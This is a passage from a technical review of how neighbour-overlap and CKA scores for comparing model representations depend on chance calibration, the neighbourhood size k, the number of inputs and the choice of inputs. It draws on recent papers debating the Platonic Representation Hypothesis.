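The formula k/(n − 1) gives only the average score under random pairing, and the spread depends on the data. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each representation has a hub, a single input that is the nearest neighbour of almost all the others. At k = 1, a random pairing that matches the two hubs scores close to 1, and every other pairing scores close to 0. The average is still 1/(n − 1), but you can't tell from it how often high scores occur by chance.

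Gröger and colleagues therefore measure the whole distribution of chance scores by shuffling. Their procedure works for any similarity score that depends on the pairing:

1. Compute the score s<sub>obs</sub> for the true pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in X gets the vector of a random input in Y, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
3. Put the K shuffled scores and s<sub>obs</sub> in order from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the false-positive rate that the analyst will accept. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
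4. Rescale the true score so that the threshold becomes 0 and the highest possible score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

For neighbour overlap and CKA, s<sub>max</sub> is 1. If the two representations are unrelated, the true pairing is no different from a shuffled one, so its score is equally likely to land at any of the 201 positions. The chance that it lands above the 191st is at most 10 in 201, or just under 5%. The p-value from the same list is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s<sub>obs</sub>, plus 1, all divided by K + 1.

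When a study reports the maximum score over all pairs of layers, that maximum needs calibrating. Calibrating each pair separately isn't enough, because with 3,200 unrelated pairs and α = 0.05, about 160 would exceed their own thresholds by chance. Instead, each shuffle produces a complete grid of layer scores, and the highest score in that grid enters the list in step 3. The same shuffle must apply to every layer of the second model, and You et al. also use a single shuffle for all layers. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy the similarity between neighbouring layers, which would increase the effective number of independent attempts and usually make the threshold too high.

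In an example with invented numbers, two small models have a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold from shuffling of 0.33. Their calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.25. Two large models have a CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80, so their calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), also 0.25. The higher threshold accounts for the entire rise in CKA from 0.50 to 0.85. If the large models have a neighbour overlap of 0.150 with a threshold of 0.014, calibration lowers it only slightly, to about 0.138.

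Shuffling adds little computation for neighbour overlap, because each model's neighbour lists stay the same and only the labels change. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 52 milliseconds per pair of layers. The threshold was stable after about 50 shuffles, but Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.

The procedure also works for RTD if the analyst uses a low quantile as the threshold, because a smaller RTD means greater similarity. It does not work for the GW distance, which ignores the pairing and is therefore the same for every shuffle. The analyst can instead compare the share of known pairs that the GW search recovers with the chance level of 1/n, since a random one-to-one matching gets one pair right on average.

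### Tests on synthetic data

Gröger and colleagues tested the calibration on pairs of representations generated independently of each other, with n from 128 to 4,096 and d from 128 to 2,048. They drew the values from normal distributions and from distributions with more extreme values, and used 200 shuffles with α = 0.05. The uncorrected scores of most measures rose with d/n, and CKA rose far more than neighbour overlap. The calibrated scores stayed at zero, and the false-positive rate was at most 5% in every configuration.

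To check that calibrated scores could still detect real agreement, they added a shared component to both representations. The detection rate rose quickly as this component grew stronger. When they instead increased the noise until it overwhelmed the shared component, uncorrected scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to almost zero.

To test layer search, they built pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers each, with d eight times as large as n. The highest uncorrected CKA score rose with the number of layers, and it still rose when they calibrated each pair of layers separately. When they calibrated the maximum itself, it no longer depended on depth. Shi and colleagues object that calibrating a maximum can reverse a real trend with model size.

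The false-positive result is mainly a check on the code, because Gröger and colleagues prove that the rate cannot exceed α under an assumption that their synthetic data satisfy by construction. The detection result is more informative, but the shared component was simple and confined to a few directions. Better support comes from a comparison with debiased CKA, which computes its correction algebraically instead of by shuffling. The two methods gave nearly the same values both with and without a shared signal.

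### When the inputs come in groups

The proof assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that if the representations are unrelated, the true pairing is statistically indistinguishable from any shuffled one. Inputs that come in groups can violate this assumption.

A dataset might contain 1,000 video frames, 20 from each of 50 videos. Frames from one video look almost the same, so nearly any network will place them close together. With k = 10, all of a frame's nearest neighbours then come from the other 19 frames of its video. Even if two networks arrange the frames within each video in unrelated ways, they will share 10/19 of the neighbours on average, an overlap of about 0.53. An ordinary shuffle scatters the frames across videos and gives a chance level of 10/999, or about 0.01. The calibrated score would therefore be above 0.5, although the two representations have only the grouping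 by video in common.

The analyst can correct for this by shuffling in a way that preserves the groups. If frames are shuffled only within their own video, the chance level becomes 10/19, and only agreement beyond the grouping raises the score above it. Alternatively, the analyst can swap whole videos and keep their frames together. Both methods require knowing the groups, and a dataset collected from the web may contain near-duplicates that nobody has labelled.

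### A score above chance can still be low

A p-value measures how hard a score is to explain by chance, not how similar the representations are. With enough inputs, even slight agreement becomes significant. When Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, every pair was significant under both neighbour overlap and CKA. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles. The p-values therefore could not distinguish strong from weak agreement, although the calibrated scores of the two measures followed different trends.

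Dividing a score by its chance level can also mislead. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared images with their captions using very large candidate sets and found an overlap of roughly 1%, which it describes as about 800 times chance. The paper gives this ratio for 15 million candidates, but at k = 10 it fits one million, where chance is 0.00001 and 800 times chance is an overlap of 0.8%. Among 15 million candidates, the same overlap would be about 12,000 times chance.

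The ratio is so large mainly because the chance level is so small. Perfect agreement scores 1, so the highest possible ratio is (n − 1)/k. At k = 10, this maximum is about 102 for 1,024 inputs and about 100,000 for a million. A ratio of 800 would be impossible with 1,024 inputs, and with a million it is less than 1% of the maximum. An overlap of 0.8% at this k means that the image and language models share, on average, one neighbour for every 12 or 13 inputs.

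Koepke and colleagues conclude that such a score indicates partial, coarse agreement rather than convergence, because identical representations would share all their neighbours however many candidates there were. The ratio shows that the overlap is not due to chance, but it is not evidence that the representations are nearly the same.

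## How does the score depend on k and the number of inputs?

With k = 10, the same image model and language model can have a neighbour overlap of 0.135 among 1,024 inputs and 0.008 among 15 million. With more inputs to choose from, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to each input, so a high overlap requires the two models to represent finer differences similarly. The ratio k/n, where n is the number of inputs, determines how close these neighbours are.

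### How close are the k nearest neighbours?

How fast the neighbours move closer depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, D, which is the number of independent ways in which an input can differ slightly from those around it. D can be much smaller than the vector length d. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable differ only in the angle, so their vectors lie along a curve and D = 1, even if d = 768. D is different from the effective dimension, which raises the chance level of CKA. The curve may bend through dozens of directions and so have a large effective dimension, but D is still 1.

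Within a small distance r of an input, the number of other inputs is roughly proportional to n·r<sup>D</sup>. Doubling r doubles the count along a curve and quadruples it on a surface. Setting the count to k gives the radius that holds the k nearest neighbours:

$$r_k \propto \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/D} .$$

For k = 10, the radius shrinks as follows, relative to its value at n = 1,024:

| n | k/n | D = 2 | D = 10 | D = 20 |
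|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.98% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 15,000,000 | 0.00007% | 0.008 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

In ten dimensions, almost a thousand times as many candidates only halve the radius. In two dimensions, they reduce it to about 3%.

Koepke and colleagues measured the change in two real models. In DINOv2, an image model, the average cosine similarity between an input and its ten nearest neighbours rose from 0.717 to 0.888 as the candidate set grew from 1,024 to one million. In OpenLLaMA, a language model, it rose from 0.400 to 0.701. For unit-length vectors, the corresponding distances fell to about 63% and 71% of their earlier values. The formula gives these reductions when D is about 15 and 20, respectively. These estimates are rough, because they come from two averages and assume that the inputs are spread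 evenly, but they suggest that the radius in such models shrinks slowly.

Even a modest reduction in the number of inputs can change which ones count as neighbours. In a small set, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may have little to do with cars, because nothing closer is available. In a large set, the nearest image may show a different car in the same pose, while the nearest caption may be for the same model of car in any pose. Both are better matches than those in the small set, but they are different inputs, so the overlap falls.

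### Distance concentration and hubs

The formula for the radius describes a typical input. In high dimensions, two further effects can change neighbour lists.

The first is distance concentration, in which the distances from a point to all the others become nearly equal. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points whose coordinates follow a standard normal distribution. In 300 dimensions, none of the distances is below 20 and most are around 25. The squared distance is a sum of 300 independent terms, so its random variations largely average out. Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise can change which point that is. Two networks could therefore have nearly the same distances between all inputs and still have a low neighbour overlap.

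Concentration also produces hubs, which are points that appear on very many neighbour lists. A point near the centre of the data is slightly closer to everything than other points are. When all distances are nearly equal, that small difference puts it on many lists. Scaling vectors to unit length does not prevent this, because some vectors can still be closer than others to the average direction.

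*GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, finds hubs in all the image representations it examines. Even in DINOv2, the least affected, the most frequently listed 1% of ImageNet photographs appear in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average photograph, and 10% of all photographs appear in none. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average, and fewer than 1% of photographs would appear in no list.

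Nobody seems to have directly measured how hubs affect neighbour overlap, but a short calculation gives a rough size for the effect. Let a<sub>j</sub> be the number of lists in X that contain input j, divided by the average of this number over all inputs, and let b<sub>j</sub> be the same for Y. If the lists are otherwise unrelated, the expected overlap is about k/n times the average of a<sub>j</sub>b<sub>j</sub>. This average is 1 if the hubs of X and Y are unrelated, and larger if the same inputs are hubs in both.

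Suppose that in both representations the same 10% of inputs appear in no neighbour lists, the same 1% appear four times as often as average, and the rest appear equally often. This would raise the chance level by a factor of about 1.2, from 0.0098 to about 0.012 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. Real lists vary more than this example, but the chance level would have to rise by a factor of about 14 to explain an overlap of 0.135. Calibration by ordinary shuffling does not remove the contribution from shared hubs, because shuffling pairs the hubs of one representation with random inputs in the other.

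### From 1,024 candidates to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues started from the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions used in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They kept these as the queries, the inputs whose neighbours they look up, so they always averaged over the same inputs. They enlarged only the set of candidate neighbours, using either a million English image–caption pairs from the same Wikipedia collection or 15 million pairs from the web collection LAION-400M. They mainly compared DINOv2-base with the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, at the pair of layers that agreed best on the original 1,024.

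To keep duplicates from inflating the scores, the researchers computed a 64-bit fingerprint of each image and treated two images as duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most two bits. They also removed exact repeats of captions such as "Coat of arms", which appeared 2,716 times. These steps reduced the Wikipedia pool from 3.6 million pairs to 2.4 million and the LAION pool from 20 million to 17.3 million. They drew the final sets at random from the remaining pairs.

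At k = 10, overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, which is about one match among the 1,024 queries. In the paper's examples, most matches that remained in the large sets were near-duplicates the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. The true agreement at this scale may therefore be even lower.

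Overlap stayed about the same, however, when k grew in proportion to the candidate set. With k = n/100, k is 10 for 1,024 candidates and 150,000 for 15 million. The chance level at this setting is always about 1%, so a changing chance level cannot hide a trend.

To test whether overlap falls for any two models, Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same modality (the kind of input, such as images or text). At k = 1, the overlap between the 3-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 at all candidate-set sizes. For the base and giant versions of DINOv2, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The models in each pair share a training recipe, so a more demanding control compares DINOv2 with the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. This overlap was lower, as expected, but far more stable than the overlap between images and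 text. The same-modality scores fell by at most a factor of two. The plots of these controls extend to one million candidates, although the main text also mentions 15 million.

Several other explanations for the fall between images and text also failed:

- **Layers.** Choosing the best pair of layers again at each of six sizes up to one million did not change the pattern, and neither did correcting for this search by shuffling.
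- **Models.** The fall also occurred with larger versions of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, with two other image models, and with the language models Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. One of the image models was CLIP, which had learned from captions.
- **Captions.** A Gemini model wrote new descriptions of the million images, averaging 478 words. Overlap was higher at every size but still fell.

The team also paired the language model Gemma-2-9B with a video model, VideoMAE-v2, and with an audio model, Dasheng. They kept the same 1,000 queries and increased the number of candidates from 1,000 to 100,000. Overlap again fell at small fixed k and stayed stable at k = n/100. These checks show that the pattern is not limited to photographs, but they cover fewer models and much smaller sets, so they don't show how far the fall continues.

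### Keeping the radius fixed

A fixed k makes the neighbourhood shrink as candidates are added. Koepke and colleagues therefore also used a version called variable-k, which works as follows:

1. Choose a reference size, such as 10. For each query, find its tenth-nearest neighbour among the other queries, separately in X and in Y.
2. Use the distance to that neighbour as the query's radius, and keep it fixed from then on.
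3. In each representation, collect every candidate within the radius. The two sets may differ in size.
4. Compute the Jaccard overlap of the two sets, and average over the queries.

Suppose the candidate set has grown, and a query now has 480 candidates within its radius in X and 620 in Y, with 200 candidates in both sets. Together the sets contain 480 + 620 − 200 = 900 different candidates, so the query's score is 200/900, or about 0.22. When the queries are the only candidates, each set contains exactly ten, and the score is the ordinary Jaccard overlap at k = 10.

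Variable-k overlap stayed stable where fixed-k overlap fell, including when the number of ImageNet photographs per class rose from 1 to 49. This result is not fully independent of the one for k = n/100, because if new candidates come from the same source as the queries, a fixed radius holds a roughly constant share of them, and both versions keep k/n nearly constant. Variable-k is more useful when the candidate set becomes denser in some places than in others.

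*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that hubs appear in lists of k nearest neighbours but not in neighbourhoods of fixed radius. If all inputs share one radius, i is within reach of j exactly when j is within reach of i, so no input can be on many lists while having few neighbours itself. Variable-k does not rule out hubs in this way because each query has its own radius.

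### Neighbours that cross the boundary

Shi and colleagues proved a theorem that relates the number of neighbours an input loses to how much the two representations disagree at a particular distance. For an input i and any distance t from i in Y, the pushed-out inputs are those of i's k nearest neighbours in X that lie beyond t in Y, and the pulled-in inputs are the other inputs that lie within t in Y. The number of neighbours that i loses between X and Y is at least the smaller of these two counts and at most the larger.

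To see why, suppose that at least as many inputs are pulled in as pushed out. Then at least k inputs lie within t of i in Y, so i's new neighbours are all among them. This means i loses every neighbour that was pushed out, and each replacement is an input that was pulled in. If more inputs are pushed out than pulled in, the same reasoning works with the roles reversed.

In the four-point example with k = 1, B's nearest neighbour in X is A. In Y, A is at distance 2 from B and C is at distance 1. With the boundary at 1.5, A moves outside it and C moves inside, so both counts are 1 and B loses exactly one neighbour.

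This part holds for any data. The second part assumes that, given the distances from i in X, the distances from i to the other inputs in Y vary independently and have continuous distributions. This is generally true of two fixed networks if the inputs are drawn independently, but not if the inputs include groups of near-identical video frames. Under this assumption, there is a boundary for which the expected number of inputs pushed out equals the expected number pulled in. If κ is this number, the expected number of lost neighbours differs from κ by at most √(κ/2).

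At k = 10 and an overlap of 0.135, κ is around 8.7, so the margin is about two neighbours, or 0.2 in overlap, which is larger than the score itself. At k = 10,000 and the same overlap, the margin is less than 0.01. For small k, the theorem therefore explains why neighbours are lost but does not predict the score precisely.

As n grows at fixed k, the neighbourhood radius shrinks, so κ depends on how the two representations disagree at smaller distances. At least part of the fall in overlap therefore comes from this change of scale. Whether the score falls depends on how large the disagreement is relative to the radius. If two representations disagree by about 0.05 at every distance, few neighbours change when the radius is 0.75, but most change when it is 0.05.

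An approximate version of this argument, which Shi and colleagues do not claim to have proved, gives

$$1-\mathrm{mKNN} \approx \frac{D}{2}\,\sigma(r_k),$$

where σ(r) is the average size of the disagreement at distance r, divided by r. It applies while the loss is small. From it they conjecture what happens to overlap at fixed k as n grows without limit:

- Overlap approaches 1 if, close to each input, the two representations differ only by a uniform rescaling of distances.
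- It settles between 0 and 1 if both representations are smooth but stretch some directions differently. The disagreement then shrinks in proportion to the radius, so a constant share of neighbours changes.
- It approaches 0 if one representation keeps apart inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. For example, two photographs of a car from different sides may have nearly identical captions.

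Shi and colleagues think the collapse between images and text is consistent with the last case. No finite experiment can establish that the limit is zero, but the conjecture gives a reason to expect different pairs of models to behave differently.

### Testing scores at the same k/n

They tested this on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs and captions from COCO. At k = 10, the median overlap of 15 vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Overlap fell more slowly or hardly at all for two other kinds of pairs. The table below gives the slope of log overlap against log n, and its last column shows the corresponding effect of doubling n.

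| Pair | Median slope | Overlap after doubling n |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M language models from different random starts (4 pairs) | −0.01 | 99% of its previous value |
| Two vision models (10 pairs) | −0.21 | 86% |
| Vision and language (15 pairs) | −0.57 | 67% |
| Random pairing | −1.00 | 50% |

Chance agreement accounts for part of the steep fall in the vision–language score as the number of inputs grows. With 256 inputs, the score is 0.091, and chance alone would give 0.039. After correction for chance, the median still falls as inputs are added, from about 0.054 to 0.008, but this is a factor of seven, compared with eleven before correction.

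When the researchers compared scores at the same k/n, most of the differences disappeared. Ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs and 100 among 10,000, for example, test the same scale. The medians for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4%, while those for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. The researchers then replaced the language models with three sentence encoders, which are trained to produce one vector per sentence. They had fixed the criterion for stability before computing any of these scores, and overlap at the same k/n met it for both k = 10 and k = 100.

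This supports using k/n to compare studies with different numbers of inputs, provided k is not too small. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. The test of whether the crossing theorem predicts overlap on new data was not run as planned, because every method for estimating the required quantities failed a preliminary check. No pair showed rising overlap, but the rule for detecting a rise missed the one in an artificial example built to show it.

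### What the same-modality controls settle

Koepke and colleagues conclude from the fall in the score that image and language models share only coarse structure, while Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the change of scale. These readings overlap, because Koepke and colleagues also point out that a fixed k tests finer distinctions as n grows, and a change of scale lowers the score only if the models agree less at the new scale.

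In the controls, two language models still share about 60% of their nearest neighbours among a million candidates, so neither the size of the set nor distance concentration makes high overlap impossible. The image–language pairs do share fewer close neighbours than the same-modality pairs.

The controls do not show why. The language models start at an overlap of about 0.6 at k = 1 and the image–language pair at 0.058, and pairs that start low might fall faster regardless of modality. Shi and colleagues registered two predictions about how the slope depends on the level of overlap, but could not confirm or rule out either from their data. A closer control would be two vision models that differ enough to score around 0.135 with 1,024 inputs.

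Models of the same modality also receive identical inputs, while a photograph and its caption contain different information. If the caption omits a car's pose, a language model cannot arrange cars by pose, even if its representations otherwise resemble an image model's. The long Gemini captions make it less likely that missing detail is the whole explanation, but even several hundred words leave out much of an image.

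The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as convergence. Koepke's team holds that two converged models must agree at every scale, so a score of 0.008 is evidence against convergence. Shi's team treats overlap at 1% of the candidates and at 0.001% as separate criteria, and a pair of models can meet one without meeting the other.

### What a single k hides

Two pairs of representations can have the same score at one k for opposite reasons. In the earlier clustering example, the second representation shuffles 10,000 inputs within 100 tight clusters. Suppose instead that the inputs form 5,000 tight pairs, and that the second representation keeps each pair together but places the pairs at random. The expected overlaps are:

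| k | Clusters kept, order within them lost | Close pairs kept, everything else lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The two cases are indistinguishable at k = 10. Plotting the score against k separates them, because one curve rises and the other falls. The plot needs a correction for chance, because the score expected by chance rises with k.

Conclusions about trends can also depend on k. With 1,024 inputs, Gröger and colleagues found significant agreement between vision and language models at every k they tried, but the increase with model capability was clearest at small k and flatter at large k. With a million candidates, Koepke and colleagues found no such increase at k = 10 but did find one at k = n/100. These results are compatible, because ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 inputs but only 0.001% of a million. The increase appears when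 k is around 1% of the inputs and weakens when k is a smaller or larger fraction.

The number of inputs limits how fine a scale the curve can reach. With 1,024 inputs, the smallest neighbourhood, k = 1, covers about 0.1% of the candidates. If the data have known groups, the analyst can choose k to suit them. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), which used neighbour overlap to compare layers within image networks, set k to a tenth of the number of images per class, and its findings held over a wide range of k. With 1,000 equally large classes, this makes k one ten-thousandth of the number of inputs, 100 times smaller than k = n/100.

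## How does the choice of inputs change the score?

Even when k and n stay fixed, the same two models can get very different similarity scores on different inputs. If the inputs fall into a few separate groups, two models can share many neighbours even if they arrange the inputs within each group differently. When no two inputs are much alike, a high score requires the models to match on small differences between inputs.

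### Duplicates and classes

Near-duplicates have the simplest effect, which is to raise the score. If a photograph and its caption both appear twice with trivial changes, almost any two models will place the copies next to each other. Each copy then has one shared neighbour, which adds 1/k to its score and gives it the maximum score of 1 when k = 1.

When different images share a caption, such as "Coat of arms", a language model gives every copy of the caption the same vector. In a sample with many such copies, the tie-breaking rule determines which of them count as nearest neighbours. An image model still ranks the different coats of arms by their appearance, so the two models' lists of nearest neighbours are unlikely to match.

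Classes of similar inputs work like larger groups of near-duplicates. Suppose that 1,000 photographs divide evenly into classes, and that two models both keep each class tightly together and far from the others. They agree on nothing else: the order within each class and the arrangement of the classes are unrelated. With k = 10, the expected overlap depends on the size of the classes:

| Photographs per class | Number of classes | Expected overlap |
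|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.02 |

When each class has five photographs, a photograph's ten neighbours in both models include the other four members of its class. The remaining six come from other classes and match between the models only by chance. With classes of 20, the score is 10/19, as in the earlier example with 20 frames per video. The score peaks at 1 when each class has eleven members, because the ten neighbours are then exactly the rest of the class.

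Koepke and colleagues found a similar effect in real image models. When they repeated the usual k = 10 comparison on ImageNet with one photograph per class, pairs of vision models scored between 0.48 and 0.68 after calibration. Models from the same family agreed most, while small models and models from different families agreed least. With twenty photographs per class, the scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. Class membership alone would give at most about 0.53 here, so the models also agree somewhat within classes. But the narrower range makes it harder to tell which models are most alike.

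### Several captions per image, several images per caption

Neighbour overlap assumes that each input in one representation has exactly one partner in the other. But a photograph can be described in many ways, and a description can fit many photographs. Koepke's team dropped this assumption in a test on CycleReward, a dataset that includes 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real image. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, as in their experiments with larger candidate sets.

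The researchers used one image–text pair per prompt, or one per real image, as queries. They kept these queries fixed and added the remaining images or captions to the candidate set, one per source at a time. With 12 images per prompt, the same text vector appears in 12 rows, so an ordinary search would return copies of the query. They therefore kept one copy of each text as a candidate and excluded the query's own text. A retrieved image counted as a match if it belonged to a retrieved text, even if it was not the image first paired with that text. The main text describes this rule, but the appendix gives only the standard overlap formula for this step, which would lower the score further if applied to individual rows.

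At k = 10, overlap fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as images were added, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as captions were added. Much of this fall follows from the experiment's design. Once a prompt has 12 images, each image has 11 others from the same prompt that are probably closer to it than any other image, and these would fill all ten places in the image model's list. None of them can match, because the language model's list excludes the prompt they share, so the overlap would be zero even if the two models arranged the prompts identically.

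Overlap also fell at k = n/100, although it had stayed stable at that setting when both modalities grew together. Here only one modality grows. With 1,000 prompts and 12,000 images, for example, k would be 120, which is 1% of the images but 12% of the distinct texts.

The researchers therefore regard the fall as a limitation of the protocol. If the models really agreed less on the larger sets, RSA and CKA should have fallen too. With several images per prompt, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. With several captions per image, CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 and RSA between 0.37 and 0.40. CKA's stability is unsurprising, since repeating every row the same number of times leaves CKA exactly unchanged, and near-copies should barely change it. But that stability does rule out a large change in how the models arrange the prompts relative to one another.

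Variable-k overlap, which keeps each query's radius fixed, was also stable. In this version, the researchers replaced each image or caption within the radius with its source and counted each source once, so items from the same source could not displace other neighbours.

The fall also occurs outside generated data. Before deduplication, 24.6% of the images in the Wikipedia collection had more than one caption, and 7.1% of the captions had more than one image. The team selected 4,975 captions with five different images each, and 4,975 images with five different captions each. Overlap fell as the number of images per caption rose from one to five, and also as the number of captions per image did.

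### Averages instead of single inputs

Extra captions can also raise agreement if the analyst combines them into one point instead of adding each as a separate point. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) averaged the vectors of several captions for the same photograph and measured how well a linear map could predict one model's representation from the other's. Prediction improved until about ten captions per photograph. Averaging several generated images for one caption also helped, up to about seven images. In both cases, the averaged modality became easier to predict, as one would expect if averaging removes details specific to one caption or image. Linear prediction is a different measure from neighbour overlap, but *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) reports a similar gain for videos, where using ten captions per video instead of one raised alignment scores by about 60%.

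The average of ten captions is closer to what the captions have in common than a single caption is, and the average of all photographs of dogs is closer to a general concept of a dog. Two models may represent the relations between such concepts similarly but those between individual dogs differently, so a high score for averages doesn't imply a high score for single inputs. Averaging by class also raises the chance level by reducing n. With k fixed at 10, replacing 1,000 photographs with 50 class averages raises it from 0.01 to 0.20.

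### What the two halves of a pair have in common

A caption can also contain information absent from the image, such as the year a bridge was built. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested how such unique information affects agreement. They took the Wikipedia images and captions from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and had GPT-4 write ten new captions for each image, with the share of information not present in the image rising from 10% to 100%. Using a separate sentence model, they confirmed that the new captions moved steadily away from the originals in meaning.

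They then measured the neighbour overlap between language models and DINOv2 models of several sizes. The highest overlap among the pairs fell as the share of unique information rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The images and trained models stayed the same, so the change in the captions must have caused the fall. At 100% unique information, a caption has nothing to do with its image, so a low score there is mainly a check that the measure works. The intermediate levels are more informative because real captions usually fall there.

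The paper also includes an experiment on artificial data, which is easy to confuse with the caption experiment. Two inputs shared some features, and each also had features of its own. The researchers trained a separate network on each input to predict a label, and varied how many of the features that determined the label were unique to one input. The highest agreement, measured with debiased CKA, again fell as that number rose. The inputs contained the same shared features every time, but the usefulness of those features for the training task changed. This experiment therefore shows an effect of what networks learn to extract, whereas the caption experiment shows an effect of the inputs chosen for the comparison.

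Two modalities can also be hard to align when they contain the same information but encode it differently. In further artificial data, the researchers passed one of the inputs through a series of reversible nonlinear transformations, which lose no information. Agreement fell as the number of transformations increased.

### Common and unfamiliar inputs

Similarity scores might also be higher for inputs that resemble those common in the training data. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested this with single English words, whose frequency is relatively easy to measure. They sorted common words by frequency and computed neighbour overlap at k = 10 for windows of 500 words, starting a new window every 250 words. Every window had the same k and n, so the chance level was always about 0.02.

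Overlap was consistently higher for more frequent words, both among language models and between them and text-embedding models (models trained to produce one vector per text). It fell roughly linearly as f<sup>−1/2</sup> rose, where f is the average frequency in the window. The proposed explanation is a simple model in which each vector is a sum of directions for the word's attributes plus an error from limited training data. In ordinary statistics, the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a word seen four times as often should have half the error. Larger errors make it more likely that two models pick different neighbours.

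The trend persisted among words that every model treats as a single token, and among nouns, verbs and adjectives tested separately, so differences in tokenization or part of speech don't explain it. The evidence for the square-root law is still weaker than the good fit suggests, because neighbouring windows share half their words and many other falling curves would look similar. The word frequencies also come from general collections of text, not from each model's training data. Rare words might also have fewer close relatives in their window, which would change the class structure as well as the familiarity of the words.

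Bangachev and colleagues also found that subtracting the dataset's average vector and scaling the results to unit length raised overlap for nearly all pairs of models. Because the average depends on which inputs are in the dataset, adding new inputs can then change the angle between the vectors of two existing inputs, even if neither model has changed.

Inputs unlike the training data can lower the similarity score. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) altered 10% of the test images and compared pairs of small image networks that differed only in their random initialization, using a measure that scores each input separately. The altered images had lower scores than the others for several kinds of alteration. Unfamiliar inputs do not always have this effect, since representations in the early and late layers of language models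 were still similar for Wolfram and Schein's random strings.

### Do rankings survive a change of dataset?

If absolute scores depend so much on the inputs, it might be safer to ask only which pairs of models are more alike than others. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt et al., 2024) tests whether such comparisons carry over from one dataset to another. It computes CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlates these scores between every two datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs of models keep their relative positions exactly.

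The correlations averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Squaring the average gives 0.57, so the scores on one dataset typically account for a little over half of the variation in the scores on another. That is enough to tell very similar pairs from very dissimilar ones, but not to rank pairs that score close together. Middling scores also varied most between datasets.

The training objective affected how consistent the similarities between models were across datasets more than architecture or size did. Relative similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. They were least consistent between models trained with class labels and models trained on image–text pairs. Medical images and photographs of aircraft types often gave different relative similarities from the other datasets. On datasets restricted to one domain, such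 as flowers, pairs of models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, but on ImageNet many accurate models had quite dissimilar ones.

Ciernik and colleagues found similar trends with RSA and a version of CKA that gives more weight to close inputs. They did not test neighbour overlap. It depends directly on which inputs are close together, so there is no good reason to assume that its rankings are more stable.

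### How uncertain is a score?

The score varies slightly between samples of inputs from the same dataset. The simplest way to measure this variation is to draw several subsets without replacement, compute the score on each, and report the average and the spread. Bangachev and colleagues, for example, averaged the overlap over ten random subsets of 1,000 inputs in their image and caption experiments. All subsets should have the size n for which the analyst wants to report the score, because smaller subsets raise k/n.

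When random subsets overlap heavily, the variation in their scores understates the uncertainty. Two random subsets of 1,000 inputs share 200 on average if drawn from a pool of 5,000, and about 900 if drawn from a pool of 1,100. When comparing two pairs of models, it helps to use the same subsets for both and look at the difference in scores on each subset, since a subset with many near-duplicates will raise both scores.

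The ordinary bootstrap, a standard method for estimating uncertainty, does not work here. It draws n inputs from the original n with replacement, so some inputs appear more than once. Copies of an input are at distance zero from it in both representations, so they count as shared neighbours. Each input in a bootstrap sample has one other copy on average. For unrelated representations with k = 10 and n = 1,024, this raises the expected overlap from about 0.01 to about 0.11. A true score of 0.135 would be estimated as roughly 0.22, and the resulting confidence interval could lie entirely above the true score.

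One solution is to resample only the queries. The analyst finds each input's neighbours once, in the original data, and records its overlap. Each bootstrap sample is then drawn from this list of n overlaps and averaged. This keeps copies out of the candidate set, but the interval treats the candidates as fixed, so it omits the uncertainty from sampling them.

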